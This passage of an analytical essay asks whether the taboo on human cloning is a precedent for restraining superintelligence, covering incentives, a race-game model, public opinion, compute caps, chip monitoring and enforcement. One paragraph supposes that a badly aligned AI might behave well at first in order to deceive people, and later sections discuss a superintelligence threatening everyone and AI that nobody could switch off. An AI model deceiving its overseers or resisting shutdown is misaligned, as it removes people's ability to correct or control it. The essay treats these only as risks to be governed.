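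Much of this money is a bet on future profits. OpenAI's adjusted loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). If investors stopped believing in the eventual payoff, the incentive to build AI would weaken without anyone showing restraint. For now they believe in it, and they pay for talent accordingly. Drago's *Technocalvinism* mentions a billion-dollar offer from Meta to a single AI researcher, who turned it down. No comparable offer is on record for any of the few people who can clone a monkey.

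The defender answered that eugenics was popular in polite society until the Nazis came along. The example does show that respectable ideas can lose their support. But eugenics never had nearly as many customers as AI, and mass murder discredited it.

Barnett next made a rough guess that cloning one human might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training an AGI would eventually cost only about $1 million. The cloning figure looks high for a clinic that could match the macaque experiments, because 13 surrogates at, say, $150,000 each would cost about $2 million, plus the eggs and the laboratory. It may be reasonable for the first team, which would have to adapt the method to humans. The AI figure was a forecast, and the leading companies are still spending far more.

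At today's prices, then, trying to clone a person would cost far less than building AI. A billionaire could fund an attempt with a tiny fraction of an AI company's budget, yet companies build AI and nobody makes clones. Expected value, unlike cost, can explain this. Barnett's cost argument applies to a later period, when cheaper training and the ease of copying a finished system could let many more people build one.

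He also thought the payoff from AI was bigger and would come sooner. The speed may matter as much as the size, since a company can sell a new model within weeks of finishing it. Barnett later helped turn this into a general rule. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay that keller's *Water Above the Ocean* attributes to him and two colleagues. They argue that people can regulate or delay a technology, but can't forgo one that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Cloning doesn't test that rule, because its advantages were slow and modest.

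Drago, who runs an AI startup, objects that nothing could count against such a rule, because whenever people decline a technology, the rule's defenders can say that it must not have been decisive. The objection works against anyone who judges a technology's value only after seeing whether somebody built it. But for cloning, there is independent evidence about demand. Even WIRED's reporter, who was predicting a clone within a year, described suppliers preparing for "a market that doesn’t quite exist yet", and the pet business shows that even a legal cloning market can be modest.

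Mechanize's essay makes a better point about substitutes, arguing that societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job. Cloning had substitutes too, since infertile couples could use donors and researchers could use stem cells made from skin. Drago accepts that substitutes matter and draws the hopeful conclusion that people should build AI that helps workers and make it good enough to compete with AI that replaces them. Whether it could compete for long is uncertain. If it could, people would lose much less by giving up AI that replaces workers.

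### Races

If AI is a race, a side that stops may let the other win. Grace uses simple games to examine when that is a good reason to build. In one, two sides each choose whether to build a powerful AI. Each side that builds gives up 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if either side builds, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which both sides lose 10 instead.

Grace gives the results for p = 0.5. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it loses 1 on average and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 6 on average. She doesn't derive the points at which the best choice changes, but they follow from her numbers. For any value of p, one side's average payoffs are:

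| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If the other side holds back, building is the better choice when 9 − 20p > 0, or p < 0.45. If the other side builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10p > −10, or p < 0.9. So when the risk p is below 45%, each side does best to build whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Between 45% and 90%, each does best to copy the other. Above 90%, building is never the best choice.

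When p is in the middle range, whether a side should build depends heavily on how much it trusts the other side not to. At p = 0.5, it should build if it thinks the other side is more than 20% likely to build.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If the shared loss is 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, which makes it easier for two sides that trust each other to hold back. The upper threshold stays at 90%. In this game, a side that expects its rival to build faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it builds too, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice.

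Unlike with AI, another country's clones take nothing from yours, so the transfer of 10 disappears. A clone doesn't threaten the world either, so the shared loss should go too. A side that clones still loses 1, but cloning would presumably benefit whoever paid for it. Each side should therefore clone if its own benefit is more than 1, whatever the other side does. People who abstained from cloning were never in a race, so we can't infer from their abstention whether rivals in a race can hold back.

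Military advantage might have been an incentive to clone if any country had wanted an army of cloned soldiers. But the first recruits would have taken about eighteen years to grow up, giving rivals a long time to prepare.

The simple game probably makes racing look too attractive at low levels of risk. In Grace's more detailed model, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half the benefit of one side's safety work also goes to the other. In one example, AI that doesn't share human goals has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is racing as fast as it can and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best choice is still to put all effort into safety and let the rival win, because this gets the rival halfway to full safety. This result depends on the rival using the research, but it shows that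 one side can't safely infer that it must race because its rival is racing, even when the risk is fairly small.

### If builders expected to lose too

Barnett's argument about payoffs assumes that AI would be good for the people who build it. Grace challenges that assumption with a comparison to eating sand. If AI would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, a rational company would have no more reason to build it than a person has to eat sand. The $740 billion would then be evidence of what investors believe, not of what they stand to gain. This is a strong reply, and if the danger is that great, AI would benefit nobody and should be easier to give up than cloning, which offers a few people something they want.

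Builders would have to believe it, however. Grace is fairly optimistic about persuasion. She had little trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and the typical machine learning researcher in the surveys she cites already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. But that is far below the 45% threshold in her simple game, and only about equal to the lower threshold that applies if the shared loss is 100. She also observes that many people who worried about AI safety went on to work on capabilities, and some now run the companies. She takes this as a sign that such people already consider AI risky, but it also shows that people can take the risk seriously and build anyway.

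They may have private reasons to accept it. Grace mentions the hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to give people alive today very long lives, which any delay might prevent. Others fear that a rival with worse values would build advanced AI anyway.

Barnett doubted that the whole world would agree on the danger, because the arguments are speculative and a badly aligned system might behave well at first, if only to deceive people. The defender of the cloning comparison agreed that this was a massive problem and likened it to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019. He or she feared that governments might not act before a catastrophe with many casualties.

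Opponents of cloning had a much easier job than opponents of AI have, because they could point to the failed pregnancies and sick calves from animal cloning as evidence of the danger. Producing that evidence harmed no humans. The equivalent for AI would be a demonstration of the danger in a system too weak to do much harm. If researchers can produce one that convinces sceptics, the incentives could change quickly.

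### Could a taboo form around AI?

A taboo can restrain people who don't accept the argument behind it. Barnett thought a taboo on software would be hard to create, since few people feel disgust at a chatbot. The defender replied that people might start to feel it, perhaps within a year or two, once AI models controlled robots that could do their jobs.

Dislike of AI is now common in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September poll included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

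But worry becomes a taboo only when people refuse to take part and think badly of those who do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A taboo confined to the nervous countries would slow their companies and leave companies elsewhere free to continue.

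Advocates might do better to aim for a taboo on superintelligence alone. People who use a chatbot every day could still regard a company that tried to build superintelligence as reckless, just as people who approve of fertility clinics disapprove of cloning babies. They would need a clear idea of where ordinary AI ends, but AI has no dividing line as obvious as pregnancy is for cloning.

People who debate the cloning precedent disagree about how the taboo began. Some trace it to the Second World War, when Nazi crimes made anything resembling eugenics suspect and weakened resistance to regulating biotechnology. If they are right, the taboo drew on the memory of a catastrophe, and a taboo on AI might need a catastrophe of its own. A sceptic replied that the first few papers in a quick search on the ethics of cloning didn't seem to mention the Nazis. The sceptic also pointed to experiments that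 make viruses more dangerous, which people seem to disapprove of because of the danger itself, though their disapproval may not be strong enough to stop the work.

Kass's objection to human cloning was about procreation and the family. Governments moved against cloning people within months of Dolly, without waiting for a disaster and before anyone was selling it. Nobody's job or savings depended on whether it was allowed, and voters didn't have to give up anything they already used.

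## How detecting a violation compares

As far as anyone knows, the norm against cloning people has held, even though no treaty sends inspectors into fertility clinics to look for cloned embryos. Critics of the comparison with AI argue that a rule against superintelligence would need a way to verify compliance, because governments and companies would suspect each other of cheating. How much this objection matters depends on how clearly a rule can define the forbidden act, whether outsiders can see it, how many violations the rule can survive, and what anyone can do about a violator.

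### Defining the forbidden act

For cloning, one sentence can nearly define a violation. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) defines the act as placing in a uterus a human blastocyst made by nuclear transfer. A doctor who transferred human embryos before they became blastocysts, as the Shanghai team did with macaques, would not literally meet this definition. Many national laws also miss newer ways of making a clone because, as Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning*, most of them refer to somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT). Better drafting could close both gaps.

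Governments found it much harder to agree on how much to forbid. According to *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning law around the world, every country agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal, but they disagreed about research cloning. Those that wanted to ban both feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning. In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put off the subject for two years, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. The Assembly took it up again after one year, with no more success. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reported that about 60 countries then backed Costa Rica's proposal for a total ban, while Belgium and 19 others wanted to let each country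 decide on research cloning.

The committee gave up on a treaty and settled for the 2005 declaration, which opposes human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity. Russia and Japan both wanted to leave room for research cloning, but they read this phrase in opposite ways. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that Russia's delegate found the text balanced and voted for it, while Japan's found it hard to interpret as permitting the research and voted against it. Canada and Norway also voted against it, although both banned every kind of human cloning at home.

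UNESCO's bioethics advisers also failed to bring about a treaty. Langlois recounts that their working group recommended one in 2008, backed away from it in 2009 and returned to it in 2010, and that UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. The outgoing chair of the expert committee thought countries would never reach consensus because they disagreed about the status of the early embryo.

The failure did little damage, because each country could still outlaw cloned pregnancies on its own and leave the research alone. AI has no such obvious line between what to ban and what to allow, so some advocates define the ban by outcome, covering any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) objects that nobody could apply such a law until the harm had happened, and that nobody would be left to apply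 it after extinction. She wants the law to name precursors, as nuclear arms control does with set quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, she offers abilities such as systematic deception and self-replication without human help, but only as illustrations.

A regulator can only test for such abilities once somebody has built the system, but a company has to plan the amount of compute in a training run in advance. This is a good reason to use compute as a proxy, and Aguirre (2025) does so in *Keep the Future Human*, while calling it "very imperfect". He proposes caps of $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running, and wants companies to report every model that exceeds a hundredth of either figure.

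The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, would set a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took four or five times that many operations to train. Two proposals with the same purpose can differ this widely because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

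Hernandez expects companies to exploit any compute limit. Their lawyers would look for ways to stay under the limit while building what it was meant to prevent, much as multinationals legally avoid taxes. She is probably right about this, and right that a workable ban has to cover precursors. But the UN divided over banning research cloning, a precursor of reproductive cloning, because many governments wanted it for medicine. Large training runs also have many uses besides superintelligence, so the wording that would make an AI ban enforceable would also give more countries a reason to reject it.

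### Seeing it happen

A cloned pregnancy would look like any other pregnancy begun in a fertility clinic. The National Research Council panel observed that private American clinics outside federal regulation already had many of the necessary tools, and that data on experimental fertility procedures were often incomplete or hard to find. A couple who had a cloned child might well keep it secret, since strangers would see only a strong family resemblance. So we can't be certain that no cloned child exists, but it is unlikely, because at the success rates seen in monkeys, dozens of women would have had to take part and all stay silent.

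Checking a public claim of cloning is much easier than finding a secret clone. A daughter normally gets half her nuclear DNA from her mother, but a clone would get virtually all of it from her. After Clonaid announced the birth of Eve, supposedly her mother's clone, a former television science editor, Michael Guillen, offered to arrange a test. NNBW (2002) reported that an expert would take samples from mother and baby, and two independent laboratories would compare them. Clonaid promised to cooperate, then said that the parents had refused. Within two weeks, Guillen suspended the effort because his scientists had no access to the family, and he said the whole thing might be "an elaborate hoax". According to CBS News' *Clonaid Loses A 'Witness'*, even Clonaid's chief executive, Brigitte Boisselier, accepted that the claim needed outside testing to be credible.

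Nobody needed to force Clonaid to take a DNA test, because most people stopped believing the company when it didn't. Public disbelief works well against anyone who wants to be famous for cloning a human, but it doesn't catch people who only want the child, because they have no reason to announce the cloning.

Frontier AI is much easier to detect than human cloning, at least for now. Aguirre estimates very roughly that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform $10^{18}$ operations per second, so a training run at his cap would take 100,000 of them about four months. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about half a million dollars for 16 chips, which puts the cost of the chips alone at around three billion dollars. A site with that many chips would also use a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.

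The supply chain also helps, because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre proposes that manufacturers build security features into each chip. A regulator could then send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Other features could limit which chips connect to each other, or stop a chip from working unless the regulator keeps renewing its licence.

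Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version of this. But Scher and colleagues think remote methods could be circumvented if inspectors don't know where the chips are, and they want inspectors to have continuing physical access until tamper-resistant mechanisms are ready. Their caution seems justified when the possible cheats include governments, which can take their time dismantling a chip.

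MIRI's proposal would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, without monitoring. By Aguirre's rough figure, 16 H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the forbidden $10^{24}$ operations. Anyone trying to cheat would have to wait that long or combine many small sites.

Better algorithms could make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for a little over six years, a run of $10^{24}$ operations could produce what takes $10^{27}$ today, and Aguirre's cap would be a thousand times too high. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.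 Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they don't think anyone should.

Barnett made a related objection to the cloning comparison. The chips used for AI also run video games, so a taboo on the hardware would cover many uses people consider harmless. The defender replied that, at least at first, only huge concentrations of chips would need to be illegal. That is true today, but how long it stays true depends on the algorithms, which is why MIRI's plan restricts some AI research as well as training.

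Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, is less worried. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he predicts that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent moved to other industries. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, when people did nearly all the research. It is weaker if AI can do part of the work. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies already say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. If a pause left existing models running, they might therefore continue to do some of the research.

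Like AI development, cloning could become harder to detect as its methods become more efficient. A method that needed two women instead of dozens would leave far fewer witnesses.

### How many violations the rule can survive

If Clonaid's 14 cloned children had been real, there would have been a scandal and possibly serious harm to the children and the women who carried them, but hardly anyone else would have been harmed. The first clone would not have made the next one much easier to produce, since each child would still have taken eggs, a surrogate and many failed attempts. The norm could be broken that many times and still protect nearly everyone.

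A finished AI system is different because it is software. Barnett pointed out that after one rich person has paid to train a powerful system, anyone with the file can run it on other hardware. MIRI's researchers go further and think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would threaten everyone. If they are right, a rule that stopped 99 projects out of 100 would still fail. They also want to stop development well before superintelligence, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which would be much more intrusive.

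Even without theft, new capabilities spread quickly. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and modify the models. Nobody can recall a model once thousands have downloaded it. Companies that keep their weights private may still not stay ahead for long. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months.

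Governments would therefore probably do better to stop a dangerous capability from being invented than to contain it afterwards. Heninger argues more generally that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Inventing something takes a rare combination of skilled people, money and institutions, usually gathered in one or a few cities. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, it typically doesn't re-form abroad. Copying is easier because the design exists and everyone can see that it works. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only the United States and France developed them independently.

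The history of cloning supports him. Mitalipov's group needed six years to get from cloned monkey embryos to cloned human ones, but other scientists could then read what it had discovered in a few lines. Greely writes that the secret ingredient turned out to be caffeine in the culture medium, and that other laboratories quickly replicated the result.

For AI, Heninger's claim is good news only if the leaders stop and the followers can't go on without them. A gap of only six months could mean that the followers mostly copy and would stall soon after the leaders stopped, or that they are nearly able to lead themselves. Scher and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. They expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would close the gap, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of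 years.

### What enforcement would involve

MIRI's proposed agreement would begin with the United States and China and then bring in nearly every other country. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Member states would look for existing chips using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips as they left the factory. They would also interview researchers, since Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. A country that refused to comply would face export controls, then sanctions, then other measures to disrupt its work.

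*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enforcing a ban may require military force against a state determined to build superintelligence. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

Nobody has proposed military strikes to prevent human cloning. Restraint depends on national laws, which some countries lack, and on the disapproval of employers, funders and colleagues. The National Research Council panel doubted in 2002 that voluntary restraint would be completely effective and called for a legal ban with heavy penalties, but Congress never passed one. Langlois reports that critics consider the UN declaration too weak to stop rogue research. So far, these weak measures seem to have been enough.

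Bans on human cloning and embryo editing work mainly by punishing people afterwards. He Jiankui went to prison after the edited children had been born. Late punishment is tolerable when the harm is limited and the sentence may deter the next person, but it would be useless against an AI system that nobody could switch off. Professional disapproval would also help less with AI, because many of the people whose disapproval would count are building it. Whistleblowers might help more, since a large training project has many employees and any of them could report it.

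Even MIRI's elaborate system might fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might run a secret project, and that leaders who suspected one might have to choose between accepting the risk and cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Because the plan leaves existing chips in place, a country that quit openly could also start training quickly. Destroying the chips would give others perhaps a decade to respond, but would sacrifice the ordinary uses of AI that the plan is meant to preserve.

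The need for verification is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, but the cloning precedent doesn't refute it. A norm can hold without inspectors, as the one against cloning people apparently has, even since 2018, when breaking it probably became feasible. But few people wanted to break it. The Soviet Union was more strongly tempted by biological weapons, and it went on developing them after signing the 1972 convention against them, which had no inspectors. The history of nuclear weapons is better evidence of whether inspectors can hold back a government that badly wants a technology, and that evidence is mixed. About ten countries have the bomb, and many more could have built one.
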